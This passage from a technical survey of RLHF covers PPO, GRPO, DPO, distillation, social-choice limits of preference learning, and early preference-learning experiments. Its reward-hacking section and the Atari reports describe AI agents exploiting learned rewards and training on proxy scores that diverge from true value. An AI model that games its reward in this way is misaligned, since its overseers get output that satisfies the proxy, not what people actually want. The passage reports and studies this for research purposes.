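| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 2.63 | 1.62 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 2.86 | 1.95 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy's reward minus its KL penalty is 2.00 − 0.77 = 1.23. Always answering C would give a reward of 3 but incur a penalty of log 10, or 2.30 nats, for a net value of 0.70. Staying with the reference model would give 0.60. Best-of-16 is nearly as efficient as the optimal policy. If β is set so that the optimal policy also lies 1.62 nats from the reference model, its average reward is 2.67, compared with 2.63 for best-of-16.

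Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies each product and Z by the same factor, so the optimum stays the same. The arbitrary constants left in a reward model trained on comparisons therefore don't affect the result. Doubling every score, however, has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret unless we know the scale of the reward model's scores.

The exponential also allows very large changes. An answer with a millionth of another's probability needs a score 13.8 × β higher to become equally likely, which is only 1.4 higher at β = 0.1. Best-of-16 could raise the same answer's probability to at most 16 in a million. With the exponential, a high enough score can make any answer likely unless its original probability is exactly zero.

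Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the same formula appears in older models of human choice. In those models, the penalty can represent a person's limited capacity to process information, and the reference distribution can represent a default habit. Zeng and colleagues also note that the formula is hard to use directly because computing the optimum requires knowing every available answer. Z is a sum over all possible answers, and with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible answers of just ten tokens.

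One way around this is soft best-of-n, which *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) analyzes. A program draws n answers from the reference model, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β) instead of always taking the highest-reward one. As n grows, the distribution of the picks approaches π*. This again leaves the language model unchanged and requires n samples per query. To change the model itself, developers have to adjust its parameters so that its output distribution moves toward π*, without computing π*.

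### One PPO update

Policy-gradient methods do this by trial and error. They sample answers from the current policy and make each one more or less likely according to how it turned out:

gradient = average of A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more likely, and A, the advantage, is how much higher the answer's reward is than expected. If the reward is lower than expected, A is negative and the update makes y less likely. PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, adds a learned estimate of the expected reward and a limit on the size of each update.

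An update begins with the current policy answering a batch of prompts, while the program records the probability of every token the policy samples. Suppose one prompt is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the policy generates a story about astronauts in a rocket. The reward model gives the finished answer a score of 2.0. Answers cut off by the length limit need separate treatment, because the reward model's scores are unpredictable for incomplete answers. Lambert recommends scoring only answers that end properly and giving the others a fixed penalty.

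PPO treats each token as a separate action, so the program can apply the KL penalty to each token. If the policy gave the word "rocket" a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gave it 0.20, the penalty is β × log(0.30/0.20), or 0.04 at β = 0.1. The penalty is negative when the reference model gave the word a higher probability than the policy did. The total penalty per answer, averaged over many sampled answers, is β times the KL divergence. The program adds the reward model's score only at the last token.

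The program then calculates the return from each token onward. If the penalties from "rocket" to the end of the answer total 0.2, the return at that point is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. To judge whether that is good, PPO compares it with the expected return, which the value function estimates. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines the value function as the expected cumulative reward from a given state if the policy stays the same. This definition discounts later rewards, but language model implementations usually don't. In the middle of an answer, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far.

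For language models, the value function is a separate network, about as large as the policy, that outputs one number at every token. Training fits it to the observed returns. In InstructGPT, the value function started as a copy of the reward model. If the value function predicts 1.3 at "rocket" and the return is 1.8, the advantage is 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5, and the update should make "rocket" more likely at that position. Most implementations refine this calculation with generalized advantage estimation, which combines prediction errors from several later tokens to reduce noise.

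Generating answers is slow, so developers usually take between one and four gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with a ratio, ρ, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its recorded probability. It then maximizes, for each token,

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. Take ε = 0.2. At the first step ρ is 1, and PPO is an ordinary policy gradient. As "rocket" becomes more likely, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.36, which is 1.2 times 0.30. Beyond that point it is flat, so this token no longer pushes the parameters in any direction. With a negative advantage, the push would end once the probability fell below 0.24.

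Taking the minimum matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates for other words might have lowered the probability of "rocket" to 0.20, a ratio of 0.67. Clipping alone would replace that ratio with 0.8, leaving no gradient to correct the drop. The minimum is the unclipped term, 0.67 × 0.5, so the gradient still pushes the probability up.

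The program then discards the batch, and the updated policy answers new prompts. Clipping restrains each update relative to the policy that generated the batch, but small changes accumulate. Ten updates that each raised a token's probability by 20% would together raise it about sixfold. The KL penalty limits this cumulative drift from the reference model. Early implementations adjusted the penalty's weight, β, during training to hit a target divergence, but most now keep it fixed.

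### Comparing answers within a group

PPO in this form uses four large networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. The value function is the hardest to justify, because it only supplies a number to subtract from the return, and Lambert notes that research hasn't established best practices for training one from a language model.

REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, subtracts a simpler baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of the batch. This reduces noise in the gradient without biasing it, as long as the baseline does not depend on the answer. It adds no bias because a policy's probabilities must add up to one, so an equal push on all answers, weighted by how often they occur, cancels out. If all rewards lie between 10 and 12, for example, every sampled answer would get a strong upward push without a baseline, and training would need many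 samples to distinguish the better answers from the worse ones.

REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others. Suppose four answers have rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The first has a baseline of 0.67, the average of the other three, and an advantage of 1.33. The second has an advantage of zero, and the last two each have an advantage of −0.67. Because all four rewards belong to one prompt, the reward model's arbitrary constant for that prompt cancels. Subtracting a batch-wide average does not remove this constant, and PPO's value function has to learn it.

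DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped ratio but changes how the advantage is computed. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The usual version of GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, while RLOO subtracts it from the reward.

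Without a value function, both methods give every token in an answer the same advantage, except in GRPO's variant for process rewards. If the story about astronauts is charming but contains one false date, the date gets the same advantage as the rest of the story. Training can separate the date's effect on the reward from that of the rest only over many samples, some with the date and some without.

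Dividing by the standard deviation can make a near tie between preference scores count as much as a clear preference. Two answers scored 1.00 and 1.01 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 5, even though a gap of 0.01 under the Bradley-Terry model means that labelers are almost evenly split. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division, which makes its advantage equal to RLOO's up to a constant factor. Lambert sees a drawback in leaving it out too, because a hard problem that the policy solved once in many attempts may be the most useful one in the batch.

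Groups of answers suit generative reward models that compare two answers at a time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes an RLHF stage in which such a judge, trained on human preference data, compares every pair of answers to a prompt. The program then combines the results into one reward per answer. Comparing every pair is thorough but takes a lot of computation. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, each requiring a written judgment, whereas a scalar reward model would need only 16 quick scores.

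NVIDIA had used much the same method for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and the model's output quickly grew longer during RLHF. Most of the growth was in the long reasoning that the model writes before its answer, which was not shown to the judge. NVIDIA added a length adjustment that raises the reward for the shorter texts in a group and lowers it for the longer ones, so that the adjustments sum to zero. Comparing lengths only within a group avoids penalizing prompts that need long reasoning. A further bonus for brevity goes only to answers that also score well, so that the model doesn't learn to give short, bad answers.

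Other methods change PPO's clipping, which drops a token from the update when its ratio has left the allowed range in the direction the update would push it. The dropped tokens may be rare words at key steps of an argument. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) computes one ratio for the whole answer, averaged over its length. Clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO) limits only the weight each token receives, so every token still contributes.

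*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) shows how much of the original recipe is now optional. Its five training runs, on work such as software engineering, tool use and reading charts, all used CISPO with weights between 0 and 4. They subtracted the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, and used no KL penalty. Lambert reports that many developers have also dropped the penalty for reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards. Dropping it corresponds to letting β approach zero in the formula for the optimum, which leaves only the highest-scoring answer. That is easier to accept when the score comes from a unit test than when it comes from a learned estimate of people's preferences.

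### Direct preference optimization

All of these methods need a reward model, and most need a steady supply of new answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. Its derivation starts from the optimum found above and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Every policy is therefore the optimum for some reward, and that reward can be computed from the policy's probabilities, apart from the term with Z. In the example with β = 1, the optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.587, compared with 0.1 under the reference model, and log(0.587/0.1) is 1.77. For A, log(0.175/0.6) is −1.23. Adding log Z, which is 1.23, to each gives the original rewards, 3 for C and 0 for A.

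Z is the sum that nobody can compute, but the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Substituting the policy being trained for π* turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. Training on this loss fits a reward model as before, except that the reward model is now the policy, measured against the reference model.

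Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward model training, the step is largest for pairs where the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward, and β scales its size. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair gets the same weight.

DPO needs no separate reward model, value function or sampling during training, and developers can compute its gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples. They can also run the reference model over the dataset once, store its log-probabilities and remove the model from memory, which according to Lambert halves peak memory use. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO or similar methods on AI-labeled pairs.

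Training with a reward model and PPO is equivalent to DPO only in theory, at the exact optimum and with enough data. A reward model can score answers that no labeler saw, and PPO relies on this as the policy starts to produce new kinds of answers. DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset, which came from an earlier version of the policy or from other models. If the policy starts to produce a new kind of bad answer during training, the dataset will have no examples of it.

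The loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. If β is 0.1, and the log-probability of the chosen answer rises by 5 relative to the reference model while that of the rejected answer falls by 5, the difference in implicit reward is 1.0 and the loss is 0.31. The loss is the same if the chosen answer falls by 2 and the rejected one by 12, although the preferred answer is then about seven times less likely than under the reference model. The lost probability must go to other answers, which may not appear in the data. Lambert describes a fall in both probabilities as common in DPO, calls it preference displacement, and says that its practical effect is not well understood.

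Researchers disagree about how well β controls the distance from the reference model. Lambert says β fixes the divergence in DPO, since training moves toward the optimum that β defines. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, object that repeated passes over the same pairs let the divergence grow unchecked. The objection is convincing for ordinary datasets, where most pairs have a single label. As in reward model training, the loss can then keep falling as the gap between the two responses widens, so β doesn't define a finite optimum. Liu, Jiang and colleagues add PPO's clipped ratio and an explicit KL penalty to the DPO loss. They report much slower growth in KL divergence with similar or better accuracy on preference pairs, though their largest model had only about a billion parameters. An earlier variant, identity preference optimization (IPO), changes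 the loss so that it doesn't keep falling as the gap widens.

DPO also does not produce a separate reward model, which could be used to rank samples for best-of-n, select examples for fine-tuning and train the next policy. DPO's implicit reward can score new answers too, but this requires running both the policy and the reference model. The score also omits the term with Z, which depends on the prompt, so it can rank only answers to the same prompt.

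Online versions of DPO draw new pairs from the current policy during training and have a reward model or a language model label them, which brings back much of the extra work that DPO was meant to avoid. It is unclear how much these fresh samples matter. The developers of Tülu 3 found in 2024 that some of the answers should come from the model being trained. A year later, the teams behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two other open models, independently took all chosen answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and all rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion. This fits the delta learning hypothesis, which says that the difference between the two answers matters more than where they come from. The label in such data depends on which model wrote the answer, so it reflects human preferences only to the extent that the larger model already does. Lambert interprets direct comparisons of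 PPO and DPO as showing that DPO performs slightly worse, and considers the choice of data more important than the choice of algorithm.

### Training specialists and merging them

Recent large models usually combine several of these methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or instruction following. Each expert goes through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, with reward models built for that domain's criteria. A final model then learns from all the experts by on-policy distillation. It writes its own answers, and training reduces the KL divergence between its probabilities and those of the experts.

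Distillation has an objective similar to that of RLHF. In the derivation above, maximizing reward minus the KL penalty was equivalent to minimizing KL(π ‖ π*), where π* was a distribution that nobody could compute. Distillation replaces π* with an already trained expert, whose probability for every token is available. The final model therefore gets detailed feedback on each token, whereas a reward model gives one score at the end. The final model also inherits whatever the experts learned from flawed rewards.

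NVIDIA used a similar process for Super, the larger of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). It trained Super with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using both verifiable rewards and human feedback. It also trained specialized teachers, including one for alignment, and distilled their abilities into the final model. Lightning had only supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without RLHF.

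## Theory: what comparisons can and cannot reveal

PPO, GRPO and best-of-n all optimize a score learned from preference pairs, and DPO does so implicitly. Theorists have worked out what that score would be with unlimited labels and perfect training. More data or a larger model cannot fix faults that remain under those conditions.

### Disagreement and the Borda count

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one shared score, but labelers also disagree because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity. The labeler's instructions are also hidden context if a dataset mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness.

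With hidden context, Bradley-Terry training provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the other answers. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

The proof starts from the point where training stops. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to A's score to zero gives

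σ(r_A − r_B) + σ(r_A − r_C) + … = P(A beats B) + P(A beats C) + …

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for A in one round against every rival, and the right side is the actual number. The two are equal for every answer. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the scores must rank the answers by their actual wins.

Suppose 51% of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival with 51% of the votes, so its average is 0.51. B beats A only 49% of the time but beats C every time, for an average of 0.745. C averages 0.245. B therefore gets the top score, although a majority prefers A to B. Solving the equations gives scores of 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C, up to a shared constant:

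| Pair | Share of labels | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can reproduce all three shares. The fitted scores therefore match only each answer's total, and they rank the first pair in the wrong order. Without a KL penalty, a policy trained on these scores would always give B.

B is a defensible choice, since everyone ranks it first or second while 49% rank A last. But B's lead over A depends on C, which is harder to defend. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the fitted scores reproduce each answer's win rate against whatever mix of answers the developers sampled for labeling. In the example, B stays on top only if C makes up more than 2% of that mix. If the policy improves until it almost never produces C, new labels from the same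 people with unchanged preferences will put A first.

Under the Borda count, people can also gain by giving dishonest labels. If the 51% who favor A pretended to rank C above B, A would win, with averages of 0.51 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.49 for B.

One standard for judging the outcome is average utility, or how much people value an answer on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. The ranking can be wrong by this standard when a minority cares much more than the majority. The researchers give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Training on the users' labels makes the chatbot mention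 the grant less, which greatly harms the students who need it.

The Borda count can favor a different answer even when the majority and the average agree. In another of their cases, 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest at 0. B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average and beats each rival with 60% of the votes, but B wins the Borda count because it beats C with 90%.

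No method can always recover average utility from comparisons that record only which option each person prefers. Suppose half of all people prefer B to A by 3 units and the other half prefer A to B by 1 unit. B is then better on average. If the two amounts were swapped, A would be better, but the labels would still split evenly. A method that uses only the labels must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

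Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied hidden context in Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained reward models on the dataset and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful output. The reward model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for the one trained on both. They then trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the low end of that distribution, which penalizes answers on which the labels conflict. The better of two versions reduced the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

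To create the conflict, however, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective. In the original data, the objective was mostly clear from the prompt, so the reward model could adapt. The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it causes harm in ordinary preference data.

### Axioms from voting theory

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and evaluates voting rules by axioms that a reasonable rule should satisfy. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) applied two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the final ranking places the preferred answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every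 pair of answers, the rule returns that ranking.

The Borda count satisfies the first axiom but not the second. In the 51% to 49% example, the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair, while Bradley-Terry training returns B, A, C. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats agreement with both unanimous and majority preferences as an obvious requirement. The case for requiring agreement with majorities is weaker, because so many people in the example rank A last.

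A violation of unanimity is harder to excuse, and Ge and colleagues proved that it can happen when the reward is linear. In a linear reward, each answer has a fixed list of features, and training fits only their weights. To illustrate their construction, suppose answers differ in detail and warmth, with values (2, 1) for a, (1, 1) for b and (0, 0) for c, and each answer has a near twin. Suppose also that 60% of labelers like both features but care three times as much about warmth as about detail, while the other 40% dislike detail and are indifferent to warmth. The first group ranks the answers a, b, c, and the second ranks them c, b, a. The best-fitting weights are then about 0.27 for detail and zero for warmth.

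The twin of c is slightly less detailed than c and warmer by half that amount. The first group prefers the twin because it is warmer and the second because it is less detailed, so the vote is unanimous. But the fitted weights reward detail and ignore warmth, so c gets the higher score. The two answers are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, and the pairs on which the groups disagree determine the weights.

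Switching to another common loss doesn't help, because the proof covers a broad class of convex losses. Counting only which answer the majority prefers in each pair restores majority consistency but can still violate unanimity. Ge and colleagues therefore designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that some set of weights could place there and chooses the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote. It never ranks an answer above one that everyone prefers to it.

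The theorem applies most directly to a frozen network with a trainable scalar head. A fully trained network flexible enough to score each answer freely would rank answers by Borda count and respect unanimity. Real reward models fall between these extremes. Ge and colleagues present their results as a way to compare methods and do not claim that their rule would produce better language models.

### How much average utility training can lose

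A method can violate an axiom and still serve people well on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore asked how large the loss in average utility can be. In their model, each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability

σ(k × (u(x) − u(y)))

where u is that user's own utility and k measures how sharply users distinguish between answers. If a user picks the best possible answer over the worst 99% of the time, k is about 4.6. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population on which it does worst. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half of what was possible.

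Some loss is unavoidable. If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

which is 2.34 for k = 4.6. To see why, suppose 2.3% of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The small group votes almost unanimously, and the large group votes almost at random with a slight lean the other way. The two effects cancel, and every pair splits evenly. The special answer has an average utility of 0.023 and each of the others 0.0098, but nothing in the labels distinguishes it.

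For RLHF without a limit on KL divergence, Gölz and colleagues proved an upper bound equal to the square of that expression, or about 5.5 for k = 4.6. With a limit, the worst case grows exponentially in k. Their proof uses three answers. For example, suppose 96% of users value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 4% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. If nearly all comparisons are against c, a wins 4.6% of its comparisons and b wins 4.9%, so b gets the higher score. Suppose also that the reference model almost never produces c, and the KL limit is too tight to change that. The policy then has to choose between a and b, and it chooses b, whose average utility is 0.04, compared with 0.21 for a.

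This failure requires the answers people compared to differ greatly from the answers the policy can give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference model itself. Their results also describe only the worst outcomes a method could produce. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their setting, so it has the same distortion.

### Preferences that run in a circle

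Zeng and colleagues explain that a reward function can represent preferences only if any two answers can be compared and the preferences never run in a circle. Psychologists have long debated whether an individual's preferences can be circular, but a group's can be even if each member is consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people rank three answers from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

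If people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one, no scores can satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A. Bradley-Terry training would give all three answers the same score and predict an even split on every pair.

Munos and colleagues propose Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward model with a preference model. The preference model takes two answers as input and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because it doesn't have to derive this probability from separate scores, it can represent circular preferences, in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. With unlimited data, its estimate for a pair also doesn't depend on which other answers developers sampled.

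Without scores there is nothing to maximize directly, so the goal becomes a game between two policies. Each gives an answer, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The method looks for

π* = the policy π with the largest value of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, and no competing policy can beat it more than half the time. For the three people above, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

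To approximate the equilibrium, the policy writes one answer and an opponent, a blend of the current policy and the reference model, writes another. The reward is the preference model's estimated probability that the policy's answer wins, minus one half, combined with a KL penalty. Munos and colleagues proved that an idealized version of this procedure converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. They also tested it on text summarization, though the experiment was not meant to show that it outperforms RLHF.

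In the model of Gölz and colleagues, Nash learning has a distortion of 2.34 for k = 4.6, the lowest any method can guarantee, with or without a KL limit. It achieves this because the equilibrium policy must be preferred at least half the time over every other permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. But Nash learning is still a voting rule, and some groups lose under it. In the earlier example with a 51% to 49% split, a majority prefers A to each of the other two answers, so without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy always answers A, which 49% of people rank last.

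### Why almost any imperfect reward can mislead

Suppose a true reward exists and the learned one only approximates it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is completely safe to optimize the approximation. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and unhackable if this can never happen.

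Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two. A proxy reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. It becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random, because cleaning the attic half the time earns more proxy reward than always cleaning the kitchen but is worth half as much to the owner.

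Language models choose their answers at random. If every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of the answers' rewards, with the answers' probabilities as weights. For any policy that gives every answer some probability, the policies with the same average proxy reward include some with a lower true reward, unless the true reward is also the same for all of them. A small change to one of these lower-reward policies can then raise the proxy reward while keeping the true reward below that of the original policy. To rule this out for a single prompt, the proxy must equal the true reward up to a shift and a positive rescaling.

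Even a proxy that ranks every answer correctly can fail this test. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. A policy that gives the first and third answers equally often averages 1.5 on both measures. Always giving the second answer instead raises the proxy reward to 2 but lowers the true reward to 1. Comparisons that reveal only the order of the answers therefore cannot guarantee an unhackable reward.

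The same example shows how strict the definition is. The best policy under both rewards is to always give the third answer, so a developer who fully optimized the proxy would lose nothing. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards may be better viewed as training aids than as specifications to optimize, though they acknowledge that their conservative definition weakens this conclusion. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more permissive definition. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior is hackable only if its best policy does worse than the reference policy.

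That criterion is closer to what developers need to know, which is how far they can optimize against a given reward model before the result gets worse. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the number of comparisons and the permitted KL divergence to derive a limit on the possible gain, but finding the point at which a particular policy starts to decline requires experiments.

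### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still train a policy poorly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if the scores vary little across the answers a policy is likely to give, the policy improves very slowly, however accurate the reward model is.

The mechanism is visible in the policy gradient. For a policy that assigns each answer an adjustable log-weight, the push on answer y is

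π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Suppose a policy gives answer A half the time, answer C once in a thousand times, and answer B otherwise, and that C is the best answer and A the worst. One reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 0.01 and 3, which is the right order. A and B score close to the average, and C is too rare to matter much, so the largest push on the policy is about 0.004. Another reward model scores them at 0, 1 and 0.5, wrongly placing C below B. Its largest push is about 0.25, roughly sixty times stronger, so the policy quickly learns to prefer B to A. This error will eventually hold the policy back, because it will never learn to give C.

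Accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs therefore can't determine which reward model will train a policy best. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since a second policy that often gives C would learn quickly from the first reward model. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would enlarge the small gap between A and B, along with any error in it.

### How real labels depart from the assumptions

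Actual preference data violate most of the conditions in these theorems. The Borda result assumes unlimited labels on uniformly random pairs, but most real pairs have a single label, and developers choose which models supply the answers. Some datasets, like the one in Skywork-Reward-V2, also leave out pairs that annotators could not decide, so they understate disagreement in the population. The theorems also mostly treat one prompt at a time, whereas a reward model has to generalize from labeled prompts to new ones.

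The assumptions about people are just as strong. Gölz and colleagues measure every user's utility on the same scale from 0 to 1, so that one person's gain can offset another's loss, but comparisons don't provide such a scale. All these models also assume that people choose according to what they value. A labeler who misses a factual error or favors the longer answer out of habit gives a label that doesn't reflect what they value, and averaging over more such labelers won't correct a mistake they share.

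Theory alone can't determine how often the bad cases occur. It is easy to construct an example in which a population splits 51 to 49 with opposite views of A. To find out whether real prompts produce such splits, researchers have to measure how much labelers disagree and about what.

### Preferences as the target or as evidence

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to the goal of aligning AI with human preferences and argues that preferences represent human values poorly. A ranking omits the reasons behind it, and some values may be incommensurable, leaving a person with no settled preference between options that serve different values. A theory of rational choice also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable to act on. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow normative standards suited to their social role, such as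 that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

A defender of RLHF can reply that comparisons can serve as evidence of an answer's quality without defining it, as several doctors' opinions are evidence of a diagnosis. Ge and colleagues note that maximum likelihood, the principle behind the Bradley-Terry loss, belongs to a tradition that likewise treats people's judgments as noisy estimates of a common truth. On this view, disagreement is mostly error, and developers can overrule the labels when they have better evidence, such as a unit test or an expert's correction.

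The reply works best for questions that have a correct answer. If labelers disagree about who is president of South Africa, some of them are mistaken, and a developer can check. Interpreting evidence also requires a model of how it arose, so a developer who knows that labelers favor confident answers should discount their votes accordingly, which the standard loss doesn't do. In the Pell Grant example, though, both groups of students may be accurately reporting what is useful to them. More labels would give a better estimate of each group's size, but someone still has to decide how much a large benefit to a few should count against a small inconvenience to many.

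## Training experiments judged by people

Experiments are needed to find out how often the theorists' bad cases occur. Researchers usually train one policy on human comparisons and another in some other way, then have judges choose between the two policies' answers to the same prompts. The win rate is specific to those judges, prompts and policies. It is weak evidence that other people would prefer the same answers, or that the answers are true, since judges may not check them. Five experiments from 2017 to 2022 established the method, and the first had an independent check that the others lacked.

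### Games and robots with a hidden score

Christiano and colleagues chose eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had a score. They hid the score from the agent and used it only to measure the outcome. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of video clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. They also trained other agents on the real score, and on synthetic labels that always favored the clip with more points.

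The robots trained with 700 human labels per task did nearly as well as those trained on the real score. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful as a synthetic one and equally useful. Human labels did better than synthetic ones for a walking robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions asked contractors to favor clips in which the robot stood upright.

Results on Atari were more mixed, even with 5,500 labels per game. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the driving game Enduro, it outscored an agent trained on the real score. An agent driving at random seldom passes another car, so the real score gives it little to learn from at first, whereas contractors rewarded any progress toward passing. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, and an author labeled two of the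 robot tasks.

The researchers also taught behaviors that had no score. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. For these behaviors, the researchers gave the labels themselves and offered videos as evidence.

Agents did poorly when all the labels were collected at the start of training. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical volleys. The labels were synthetic, so careless labelers can't explain the failure. The reward model had been trained only on early clips of the agent and had learned only part of how the game is scored.

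A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added expert demonstrations to the comparisons. Without using game scores as rewards, their agents beat an imitation-learning baseline in seven of nine games and played at a superhuman level in two. The researchers also reported cases in which agents exploited the learned reward.

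### Summaries that copied their source

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and labelers hired through Scale AI picked the best of four outputs.

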